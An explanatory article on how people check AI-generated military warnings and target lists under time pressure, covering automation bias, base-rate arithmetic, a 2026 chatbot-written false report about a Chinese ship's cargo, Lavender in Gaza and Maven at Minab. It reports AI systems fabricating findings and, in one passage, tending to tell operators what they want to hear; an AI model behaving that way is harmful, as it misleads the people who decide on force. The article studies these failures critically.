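# Human review of AI-generated intelligence and threat warnings under time pressure

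## How a warning reaches a decision-maker and where people check it

Military warning means telling a commander or a government that an attack or some other threat is coming or has begun. Armed forces have used computers for part of this work for decades. Programs search radar and satellite readings for missiles or aircraft and alert a crew on watch. Newer software also searches photographs and intercepted messages, ranks possible targets and writes the summaries that officers read. In most of these systems a person must still approve an action before it goes ahead, which is usually called having a human in the loop. Human review is the step where that person decides whether to believe the machine's output, often with only minutes or hours to decide.

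Software that analyses data and gives a person a finding or recommendation to accept or reject is generally called a decision-support system. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, distinguish older systems, which follow fixed rules and always give the same output for the same input, from newer ones that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed is an older system, and anyone can check its result by hand. With newer systems, even specialists often struggle to follow how the input led to the output. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang are also wary of the word "support", because a system can weaken its user's judgement.

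### From raw data to a decision

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways on the military risks of such software, describes a system that combines information about an enemy site from intercepted messages between commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles, and social media posts from residents who have noticed unusual military movement. In the memo's example, the system produces a ranked list of targets. Suppose instead that it uses the same material to produce a warning that a missile unit on the coast is about to fire on ships offshore.

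The warning starts as separate records, each of which can be wrong. The photograph may be a week old, the translator may have misread a code word, and the post may show vehicles from another town. An enemy may also have planted any of these records. Someone with the original record and the right skill can settle many of these doubts in minutes. Others take hours because a satellite or an aircraft has to pass over the site to take a new photograph.

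Next the software labels shapes in the photograph as launchers, matches names in the intercepts to a known unit, and presents the result to an analyst with a confidence level and a list of sources. The quickest useful check is to open the photograph and look at the shapes. The confidence level is harder to judge, because a figure of 90% can be trusted only if the system has been right about nine times in ten in similar cases. An analyst on shift cannot find that out, so the people who test the system have to establish it long beforehand.

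The analyst is the first person who can ask whether the conclusion follows from the records. Analysts do this partly through verification, which means checking a claim against its underlying sources before anyone acts on it. They also look for independent corroboration, which is support from a second source that could not have inherited the first source's error. Posts by residents who saw launchers themselves corroborate the photograph, but a news site that repeats those posts adds no further support. This work can take an hour or several days for a single warning, depending largely on how many other offices hold the material.

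The analyst then writes a report that leaves out most of the evidence. A line such as "launchers at the coastal site, high confidence" appears without the photograph it is based on. In a few minutes, a reader can check whether the report names its sources, whether it separates what a sensor recorded from what the analyst inferred, and whether a second analyst has signed it. But to check the facts, the reader has to phone the author or retrieve the records.

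Watch officers in a command centre compare the report with what else they know and decide whether to send it upward. The escalation procedure is the fixed set of steps for passing a warning to higher authority, as distinct from conflict escalation, which is the growth of a conflict. The officers can ask another headquarters whether it sees the same thing, which takes minutes if somebody answers. Because they read many reports, they also have a fair chance of noticing when two rest on the same source.

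The commander is the last person to receive the warning, and in the memo's example has a military lawyer at hand. By then the choice is whether to strike the launchers, move the ships or wait. Rosen and Anderson-Samways see this stage as the main weakness of human control, because a person formally authorises the use of force after the system has already framed the decision. The commander can ask good questions, but answering most of them means returning to earlier stages of the process.

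### Minutes for an alert, hours for a report

An alert from a missile-warning sensor takes a much shorter route than written intelligence, and nobody writes a report along the way. An intercontinental missile flies for roughly half an hour, so detection, assessment and decision must together take less than that. The crew checks whether the equipment is working, whether a different type of sensor sees the same objects, and whether an attack makes sense given what is going on in the world. These checks are narrow, but crews can rehearse them because alerts arrive in a standard form. People reviewing written intelligence have hours or days and can ask much wider questions, but every report is different, so it is hard to write a checklist in advance that includes the question that would expose a report's error.

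Software is now shrinking this difference in speed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reporting that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System in the war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Maven uses computer vision and data from many sources to help identify targets. Before 2026, twenty people at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used it to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that needed more than two thousand support staff.

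Those figures measure output, not how long anyone now spends checking it. There is some reason to worry about that, because the slow route included checks that nobody had planned. An analyst who needed a day to assemble a picture had a day to notice that something did not fit, and each colleague who handled the material might question it. When software assembles the picture in a minute, people have time to check it only if somebody deliberately sets that time aside.

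### What a language model changes

People can use a language model, the type of software behind chatbots, at two points in the path, when combining the sources and when writing the report. Many people have access to tools that can do both. More than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's platform for such tools, within five months, according to department figures in TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*.

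A language model combines text from all the sources into a sentence, which may include an inference that none of them supports. A map display instead shows the items separately, such as a photograph and an intercept, and leaves the inference to the analyst. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model produces as fluently as a true one. Kahn and colleagues observe that when current AI errs, it often produces plausible but false output, where a cruder system might have failed visibly.

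Reviewers have to check AI-generated warnings differently from human ones. An experienced reader of human reports learns to slow down at a vague phrase or a clumsy transition, which may show that the writer was unsure. A language model's prose is a poor guide to where a reviewer should slow down. The dependable test is to check each claim against the record behind it, which takes up a good part of the time the model saved. Links from sentences to sources help, but a link shows only that a document exists, so somebody still has to open the document and see whether it supports the sentence.

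Officers trust a standard report because its layout used to show that a trained analyst had gone through certain steps to fill it in. A language model can fill in the layout without those steps. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an account of CNN's reporting, this happened in spring 2026 with a false report about a Chinese ship's cargo, which brought US forces close to boarding the vessel.

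Corroboration also becomes harder to recognise. If one office files a model-written report in a shared database and another office's model later draws on it, the second report will appear to confirm the first. Asking a model to check its own summary is also unreliable, since whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that, in experimental settings, researchers have seen AI systems tend to tell operators what they want to hear. An analyst who asks whether the launchers are about to fire may therefore get a "yes" partly because of how the question was worded.

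### Believing the machine too much or too little

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, and divides it into two forms. An error of commission occurs when a person follows the machine's wrong advice. On the imaginary coast, a commander makes this error by firing on farm trucks because the software labelled them as launchers. An error of omission occurs when a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a watch officer there overlooks real launchers in a photograph because the software marked nothing.

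An example from outside the military shows that automation bias can occur without AI. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Those who relied on the system accepted its figures despite substantial contrary evidence, even though this meant believing that hundreds of postmasters were thieves, which was unlikely.

Omission is the harder form to design a review for, because a person who approves or rejects alerts sees every false alarm the system raises but none of the attacks it misses. To catch missed attacks, somebody has to look at the data when the system has raised no alert.

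The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice because it comes from a machine, even when the advice is right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin consider it potentially as harmful as automation bias. It also makes automation bias harder to correct, because a crew trained to distrust its software will avoid some errors of commission but also reject some true alerts.

Time pressure probably makes automation bias worse, though sources differ. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, drawing on medical research, lists heavy workload, complex tasks and short deadlines among the conditions that make the bias more likely. It also says that precautions can reduce the bias but don't reliably remove it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say only that such conditions can increase or reduce it. Both correct and incorrect machine advice can have large effects. In the experiment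 in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%.

Alberdi (2009), writing on alerting systems in health care, objects to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests that better training or procedures will cure the problem, when some of the causes lie elsewhere. The objection is a strong one, since a person who follows a system with an excellent record may be acting sensibly and still be wrong when it matters most. How much belief an alert deserves depends on more than the quality of the system, as some simple arithmetic shows.

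### False alarms, missed warnings and the base rate

A false alarm is a warning of a threat that does not exist. A missed warning is a real threat that goes unreported, or that is reported but not believed. Every detector trades one error against the other. A radar program that alerts the crew to faint echoes will catch more missiles but also more flocks of birds, and raising the threshold for an alert reduces both. An analyst deciding whether to report thin evidence faces the same choice. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each error does, and the harm from a false alarm depends on what it triggers. An alarm that sends sailors to their stations does little harm, while one that leads to a strike may start a war. Frequent false alarms also make crews stop believing the alarms and then miss the real one.

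The belief that an alarm deserves also depends on the base rate, which is how often the threat in question occurs, before anyone considers a particular warning. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines the two:

P(attack given alarm) = P(alarm given attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm given attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm given no attack) × P(no attack)]

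In this invented example, a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 days without an attack. The chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. If the sensor sounds, Bayes' rule gives the chance of an attack that day as 0.99 × 0.00001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999), which is 0.0098, or about 1%.

Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, the sensor will raise about 100 false alarms, and there will be about one attack, which it will almost certainly detect. So only about one alarm in a hundred is real, even though the sensor is very good, because attacks are so much rarer than its mistakes. Engineers could make the sensor stricter, so that it gave a false alarm on only 1 day in 10,000 but missed one attack in ten. An alarm would then mean about an 8% chance of attack.

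If a crisis, or simply fear, leads the crew to raise its estimate of the chance of an attack that day to 1 in 100, the same formula gives about a 91% chance of an attack when the original sensor sounds. The sensor has not changed, and whether the 91% is justified depends almost entirely on whether the crew had good grounds for the 1 in 100.

A second sensor can make an attack look just as probable even when nobody already fears one. Each alarm from a sensor of this quality is 990 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one (0.99 divided by 0.001), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990. If the odds start at about 1 to 100,000, one alarm raises them to about 1 to 101, and a second, fully independent alarm raises them to nearly 10 to 1, which is again a probability of about 91%.

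That step holds only if the two reports are independent. A second report that copies the first will agree with it whether or not there is an attack, so it multiplies the odds by one and leaves the chance of an attack at 1%. Partly dependent reports help only slightly more. If the two sensors share a component, and on half the days when the first gives a false alarm the second does too, two alarms together raise the chance only to about 2%. A reviewer therefore learns more by asking where a second report came from than by counting reports.

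Figures this precise are not available for real warnings. There have been too few nuclear attacks to calculate a base rate, and past false alarms are an uncertain guide to how equipment will perform after a software update or when an enemy is trying to deceive it. The starting probability is therefore a judgement about the adversary that people have already formed when they come on shift.

### Reading a signal through existing beliefs

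The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that decision-makers tend to fit incoming information into the theories and images they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous and when they are confident of the theory. He drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards with the colours reversed, such as a red spade. The subjects took longer to recognise these cards than normal ones, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards at first. A preconception is a belief about an adversary that a person holds before a signal arrives and that shapes how they read it.

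Jervis thought it mostly a mistake to treat preconceptions as a defect that training should remove. People need a theory to interpret facts, and someone who revised theirs at every conflicting report would never hold one long enough to use it. If someone has reason to believe that a state is aggressive, it is logical to suspect its next move. In terms of Bayes' rule, a well-founded belief carries information, so ignoring it would be an error. Jervis's best example is Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler when Neville Chamberlain was wrong, but who fitted each ambiguous piece of evidence to his own view just as Chamberlain did. What someone knew and checked at the time is therefore a better test of how well they reviewed a warning than the outcome alone.

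Jervis did hold that people err more often by clinging to a belief than by giving it up too easily. He also observed that events often give a belief less independent support than its holder supposes, because the belief has already influenced how the holder interprets them. The arithmetic helps to explain this trap. A crew that expects an attack may read an unclear radar echo as a missile, then treat the "missile" as fresh proof that the expectation was right. The crew has counted one belief twice, much as a careless analyst counts a copied report as a second source. In an extreme form this becomes scenario fulfilment, in which a crew distorts incoming data to fit the event it already expects.

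One safeguard Jervis proposed is to state in advance which evidence would count for a belief and which against it, so that people can recognise a surprise when it comes. Another is to have somebody argue for the unpopular interpretation, preferably a person who believes it. He later wrote a book on the subject, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976).

### What a reviewer needs

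Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude from their case studies that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident. Practical conditions determine whether the human can prevent any accidents, and the path of the coastal warning suggests three of these conditions.

One requirement for checking a warning is access to its sources. A commander who has only the summary can check whether it is coherent, but a false summary can also be coherent. Access includes clearance to see the original intercept, a colleague who can read its language, and a way to find out whether a second report relies on the same photograph as the first.

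The reviewer also needs enough time for the check. Ten minutes is enough to open an existing image but not to obtain a new one. If the only check that could expose the error takes three hours and the decision is due in one, the reviewer is in effect guessing. A commander who knows this can sometimes move the ships and postpone the strike.

The reviewer also needs authority to stop the action. An analyst who doubts a report may only be able to attach a comment to it, while aircraft take off based on the original. If the procedure treats silence as approval, the operation goes ahead even when the reviewer is still waiting for the photograph needed to check the report.

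## The false report about a Chinese ship, spring 2026

In spring 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, commands across the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the report more closely and discovered that an analyst had produced it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation.

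Almost everything publicly known about the incident comes from one CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article, published on 18 September 2026, relied on unnamed sources. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four of these sources said the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

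### From the manifest to the boarding party

Some intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest, the document that lists its cargo, had come from US Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii, and a Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about it. At that point the analyst could have read the cargo entry and asked a specialist in nuclear equipment what the item was for. The answer is not always clear, because many of the pumps, valves and metals that a weapons programme needs also have ordinary industrial uses. CNN could not find out what the material was, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the mistake was to spot.

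There were grounds to doubt the claim, whatever the item was. Smugglers have good reason not to declare weapon parts, so a manifest is weak evidence for something so specific. Very few merchant ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, while many carry goods that could pass for them, so most such findings would probably be false even if the chatbot seldom made mistakes.

The war probably made the claim easier to believe. As Hindustan Times notes, the fighting had begun over the US vow not to let Iran have nuclear weapons, so a cargo of nuclear components was close to what American officers already feared.

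The chatbot based its answer on a combination of open-source information and secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. Accounts differ on how it obtained the signals intelligence. Hindustan Times reports that the chatbot drew on signals intelligence in government holdings. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst gave the chatbot both kinds of material. An analyst who supplied the intercepts could have checked the answer against them, but if the chatbot retrieved them itself, the analyst may never have read them.

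In both versions, the useful check was to see what each source showed on its own. If neither the manifest nor any intercept mentioned nuclear material, the chatbot had introduced the idea when it combined them. Nobody has said publicly whether the analyst tried this. Since the wrong finding went forward, the analyst either skipped the check or did it badly.

It is also unclear what kind of error the chatbot made. Most coverage calls it a hallucination, which could mean that the chatbot invented a fact, such as a cargo entry that wasn't on the manifest. The chatbot could also have read a real entry correctly and drawn the wrong conclusion about what the goods were for. Anyone who opens the manifest can catch an invented entry, but catching a wrong conclusion takes someone who knows the equipment, because every fact in the report may match its source.

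The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. A second analyst could have stopped the error by reading the manifest before seeing the chatbot's answer. The second use of AI was no substitute for this check, because its task was to present the finding, which included the cargo's identity. Whether anyone had to approve the report before release is not public.

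Once the report circulated, the people who had to act on it were working from a summary. Their fastest check was to ask the author how the cargo had been identified. An honest answer would have revealed the chatbot's role within minutes. As far as the published accounts show, nobody got that answer until aircraft were in the air.

A closer look at the report shortly before the planned operation finally revealed the use of a chatbot and the misidentified cargo. The officials learned of the chatbot only then, which suggests that the report did not mention it, or did not mention it where readers would notice.

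### Why the standard format mattered

According to *Umetna inteligenca skoraj povzročila tretjo svetovno vojno*, a Slovenian account of the incident, the analyst put the finding into the kind of report that military officials trust. They have sensible reasons to trust standard reports, which have set places for the facts, the sources and the analyst's judgement, and which arrive through official channels. Officers who read dozens of these reports a day cannot investigate each one, so they rely on the office that wrote it to have checked it.

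Filling in the layout by hand was a kind of check, because an analyst who had to describe the source of a claim would notice when there was no good one. The analyst might then go back to the records or soften the wording. When a language model writes the report, the finished page looks the same whether the analyst spent a day on the evidence or no time at all.

If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's answer unchanged, with a note that it might be important, readers would have known it was a chatbot's opinion about a cargo list. Somebody would probably have asked to see the list before sending aircraft. The first use of AI produced the error, but the second did more to make people act on it, because rewriting the answer as a standard report removed the information readers most needed to judge it.

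The format can also remove doubt expressed earlier. A chatbot may describe goods as "consistent with" nuclear use, which is true of much industrial equipment, and in a short report this may become a plain statement that the ship is carrying nuclear equipment. Nobody has published the chatbot's answer, so it is unknown whether this happened with the ship report.

HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, a summary of an opinion essay on presidential decisions, describes how an AI system could hide disagreement among advisers. In May 2011, Barack Obama's advisers looked at much the same evidence on whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan and gave him different estimates. In the essay's hypothetical, an AI system merges those estimates into a probability of 63.7%. The figure would look more precise than the advisers' answers, but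 the president would no longer learn that they disagreed or why. A reader of the ship report similarly saw one confident finding but not the steps behind it.

### When one error appears in many places

Nothing published shows that anyone mistook copies of the false report for corroboration. There was a risk of this, though, because the report had already spread widely and a correction has to reach every document based on it.

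Offices can also repeat an error without copying each other. According to HeadTopics, the essay's author expects US intelligence agencies and the armed services to rely on the same underlying models, built from overlapping data. If two agencies gave the ship's manifest to the same model, both might get the same wrong answer and truthfully report that they had worked alone. Independent corroboration therefore requires a different kind of evidence, such as a photograph of the cargo being loaded, or at least a person who identifies the goods without the model's help.

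The news coverage of the incident is a harmless example of the same problem. Dozens of outlets in several languages have told the story, but nearly all are retelling CNN's, so their agreement adds very little evidence. Some details also changed in the retelling. In Newsbomb's *Παραλίγο να ξεκινήσει πόλεμος ΗΠΑ*, a Greek version that follows CNN closely, an analyst at the Special Operations Command asks about intelligence from the Pacific command. In Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), the analyst belongs to the Pacific command. The summary line of Campbell's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (2026) turns a planned boarding into a near-attack.

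The accounts differ on how officials found the error, which affects the main lesson of the case. In the Greek version, officials examined the report more closely and discovered the chatbot's part in it. *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, published by Perfil in Argentina, adds that other officials reviewed the original data and found inconsistencies in how the cargo had been identified. If that is right, someone properly checked the report against its sources. But Perfil credits CNN for its account and names no source of its own for this detail, so it is safer to rely on CNN's vaguer wording. The officials may have gone back to the manifest or simply asked the analyst.

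### What officials have not disclosed

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's requests for comment. The ship's name and the date of the incident are not public. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, and The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says it is unclear whether it was GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own platform. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, knowing which it was would do little to help reviewers judge how likely the tool was to make such a mistake. The distinction would matter more for secrecy, because an analyst who put intercepts into a public chatbot would have exposed them.

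Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for an investigation. They wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, asking them to give inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, unrestricted access. CNN obtained the letter, according to *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), a 20 September item from the Azerbaijani outlet Report. The request covers the false report about the ship, the strike at Minab in Iran, and any similar incidents that have not become public.

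The senators' letter, as quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, rests on press reports, so it is neither official confirmation nor a second source for the incident. The senators cite "a public report" and write of a "potential AI-hallucination". They also name Special Operations Command Pacific as the command that disseminated the intelligence, while CNN's account, as retold, names it only as the origin of the reporting on the manifest. All three senators hold senior positions on committees that oversee intelligence or defence, so they may know more than they wrote. In October, NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* still relied on CNN's account.

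An inspector general could settle much of this with a few records. The chatbot's log, if it survives, would show what the analyst asked and whether the analyst had already suggested nuclear material in the question. The manifest would show whether the chatbot invented an entry or misread a real one. Records of when the analyst released the report, when the aircraft took off and when the officials found the error would show how long the mistake went unnoticed. Knowing what made the officials look again would also help.

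### Pressure to work faster

The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider has pointed out that poor sourcing is older than AI. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, and an inspection in a Saudi port found no such chemicals aboard. Banning chatbots from intelligence work would therefore not have removed the danger of acting on a bad claim about a cargo.

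Several of CNN's sources said that AI had changed the pace of work in 2026, which is compatible with Schneider's point. In Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*, some officials say that the technology is pressuring analysts to produce intelligence faster, and several sources consider younger analysts more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. One person said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy called for wider and faster use of AI, and officials told CNN that no single standard governs how the military verifies the results.

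These are impressions from unnamed people, and the published accounts include no figures for how fast analysts now work or how often they are wrong. The remark about younger analysts deserves particular caution, because older colleagues have often complained that the young trust new tools too much. The claim about pressure is more convincing because the mechanism is simple. If a tool lets an analyst write three reports in the time one used to take, managers may come to expect three, which would leave none of the saved time for checking.

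One source also told CNN that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community since such systems spread through the government. That makes the ship report look less like one analyst's lapse, but outsiders can't work out an error rate because they don't know how many reports analysts now write with AI. The known failures are also an unusual sample, since newspapers rarely learn of errors that a colleague catches the same afternoon or that nobody catches.

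### Whether the review worked

The review arguably succeeded, because no American boarded the ship. People found the error before it caused a confrontation, and they had the authority to stop an operation that was under way. A boarding also allows more time to catch an error than a missile alarm does. Officers can recall a boarding party until it reaches the ship, whereas in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to judge whether a warning of American missiles was real.

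The argument for calling it a failure is that nobody who handled the report before those officials caught the error. By then the aircraft were themselves a risk, since a Chinese crew or a nearby warship could have misread their approach. Speaking up also becomes harder as preparations advance, because each officer can assume that someone earlier checked the facts. Perfil rightly notes that the public evidence does not show whether the boarding would have led to a clash, so "almost started a war" remains one source's judgement. Even without a clash, US forces would have boarded a Chinese ship because of a false report.

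The right reading depends largely on why the officials looked again, which CNN's sources have not said. If US procedure requires a check of the underlying intelligence before any boarding, a safeguard worked, though dangerously late. But the officials may have looked again only because one officer happened to find the claim odd, and another officer might not question the next false report.

On present evidence, the failure looks more serious than the success. The published accounts don't suggest that the final check used information that was unavailable when the analyst wrote the report. The manifest and the record of the chatbot's answers already existed. It is also unclear whether the military needed to hurry. Even if the cargo had been real, a merchant ship takes days to cross a sea, and American forces could probably have followed it while a specialist read the manifest.

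## AI-assisted target lists in Gaza and at Minab

The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship had one report to re-examine. In Gaza after October 2023, and in Iran on 28 February 2026, people had to approve hundreds of targets, and software had done much of the preparation. Intelligence officers described spending seconds on each target in Gaza. At Minab, a city in southern Iran, US missiles hit a school that American records listed as a naval facility, although analysts reportedly had years to notice the change.

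### What Lavender and the Gospel reportedly did

Lavender and the Gospel are Israeli decision-support systems for finding targets. The Gospel suggests buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender suggests people. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from +972 Magazine, particularly Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), which draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

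By their account, Lavender searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents for features that known militants shared, and scored each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. The army then allowed wide use of the lists without asking reviewers to look at the raw intelligence behind each name.

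The Israeli military denies that the system decides whom to attack. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. This doesn't quite contradict the officers' account of their daily work, because the military was describing its rules. A log of when each analyst opened and approved each file would be strong evidence of whether they followed those rules, but none is public. The six officers may also have known only how their own units worked.

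The error rate of about 10% makes sense only as the share of marked people who did not belong to an armed group. If the sample was representative, that was about 3,700 of the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* calls the figure a false positive rate, which strictly means the share of non-militants whom the software marks. In a territory of about two million people, that would be nearly 200,000 people, far more than Lavender reportedly marked in total.

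Checking that the target was a man would catch few of the software's errors. According to Abraham's sources, the software sometimes picked out a man who shared a militant's name and nickname, or who used a phone that a militant had once owned. To clear him, a reviewer would have had to open the underlying records and check who was using the phone by then.

### How much time each target gets

The time available for a review follows from simple arithmetic:

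time per target = number of reviewers × hours each one works ÷ number of targets

Twenty reviewers working ten hours a day would provide 200 hours of review daily. At 20 seconds per target, they would get through 37,000 names in about a day. At ten minutes per target they would need a month, and at an hour per target about six months.

An army at war will say that it cannot wait six months, and for some targets it cannot wait a month, but the time spent on review has to be weighed against the errors it would catch. If one name in ten is wrong, reviewers who spend ten minutes on each name spend 100 minutes for every wrong name on the list. Even if they caught only half of the wrong names, each one caught would take less than three and a half hours of an analyst's time.

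Software can increase the number of targets much faster than an army can train reviewers. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that people had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system had produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. A staff used to about one new target a week would have had to review one about every 15 minutes, day and night.

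### Thresholds and casualty limits

Some scholars and later reporting, including a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, give less weight to the software than to two limits that commanders set. These are the confidence threshold, which is the score at which a person becomes a target, and the number of civilian deaths they will accept in a strike.

Lowering the threshold adds people to the list whom the software identified with less confidence, so the share of errors will normally rise. The same number of reviewers then have less time for each case, and more of the cases are doubtful. A commander who asks for more targets can therefore weaken the review without changing its rules.

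Two of Abraham's sources said that in the early weeks the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. Under this limit, a reviewer could spend a day confirming such a man's identity and still approve a strike that killed 15 of his neighbours. The limit also makes mistaken identity worse, because the people around the wrong man die as well. On this evidence, the later reporting has the emphasis about right. Slower reviews would probably have spared some of the people Lavender wrongly marked, but they would not have changed how many bystanders commanders were willing to kill.

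### The strike on the school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and its grounds. Counts of the dead differ. In March, Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) gave at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. In September, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, gave more than 150, including at least 123 children. *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE in ABC Color, gives the most detailed count, with 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic.

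The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. He had ordered an investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The investigators submitted their report in April, according to *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times.

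The Pentagon had still not published that report in late November, according to EFE. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans by Hegseth's advisers to withhold it until after the US elections at the earliest. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. Most of what is publicly known about its contents comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

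A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to conclude that the United States had carried out the strike and that the strike amounted to a war crime. In the mission's view, US forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, a failure that "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the 18-page report is not binding.

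### How the school stayed in the database

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, one of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, shows that a wall separating the school from the compound went up between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website, but US targeting records still described the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

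At least one American analyst noticed the changes and in 2019 wrote remarks about the site in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the remarks never reached commanders. Their exact content is unclear. A summary above the Los Angeles Times article calls them a warning that the site had become a school, but the article mostly describes remarks about "changes at the site". A note saying "this is a school" should have stopped the strike if anyone had read it in time, whereas a note about new walls might only have prompted a closer look.

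Other analysts reviewed the same building several more times in the following years, but none updated the targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the reporting, traces part of the problem to the database. The military built it in the 1980s, and it still depends heavily on people typing in changes. An automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

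The New York Times reported, according to The Decoder, that the military used seven-year-old imagery. That would date it to about 2019, when the wall and the playground already existed. If the date is right, old pictures cannot be the whole explanation, because even these probably showed signs of a school. The label may have mattered more. An analyst who opens a file marked "naval facility" expects to see one, and a painted yard next to a real naval base may not look strange enough to change that expectation. Jervis's account of preconceptions would predict this.

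According to former officials cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), reviewers would have had a last chance to catch errors when they looked over planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If something had seemed odd, they would normally have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. Nobody has said publicly whether reviewers requested one. US doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

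### What the Maven Smart System does

The main software in this process was the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map that combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar, intercepts and documents. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision programs draw a yellow box around anything in a video that looks like a target, and a person confirms or rejects the label. The user can then compare the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and give the order in the same program.

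Maven also uses language models to answer questions in plain language, summarise documents and look for patterns in thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude had filled this role up to the Iran war. Military Times reports that Claude also ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. If that is right, a reviewer could have received the target, its priority and the legal case for hitting it from one system, all based on the same record, so none would have corroborated the others.

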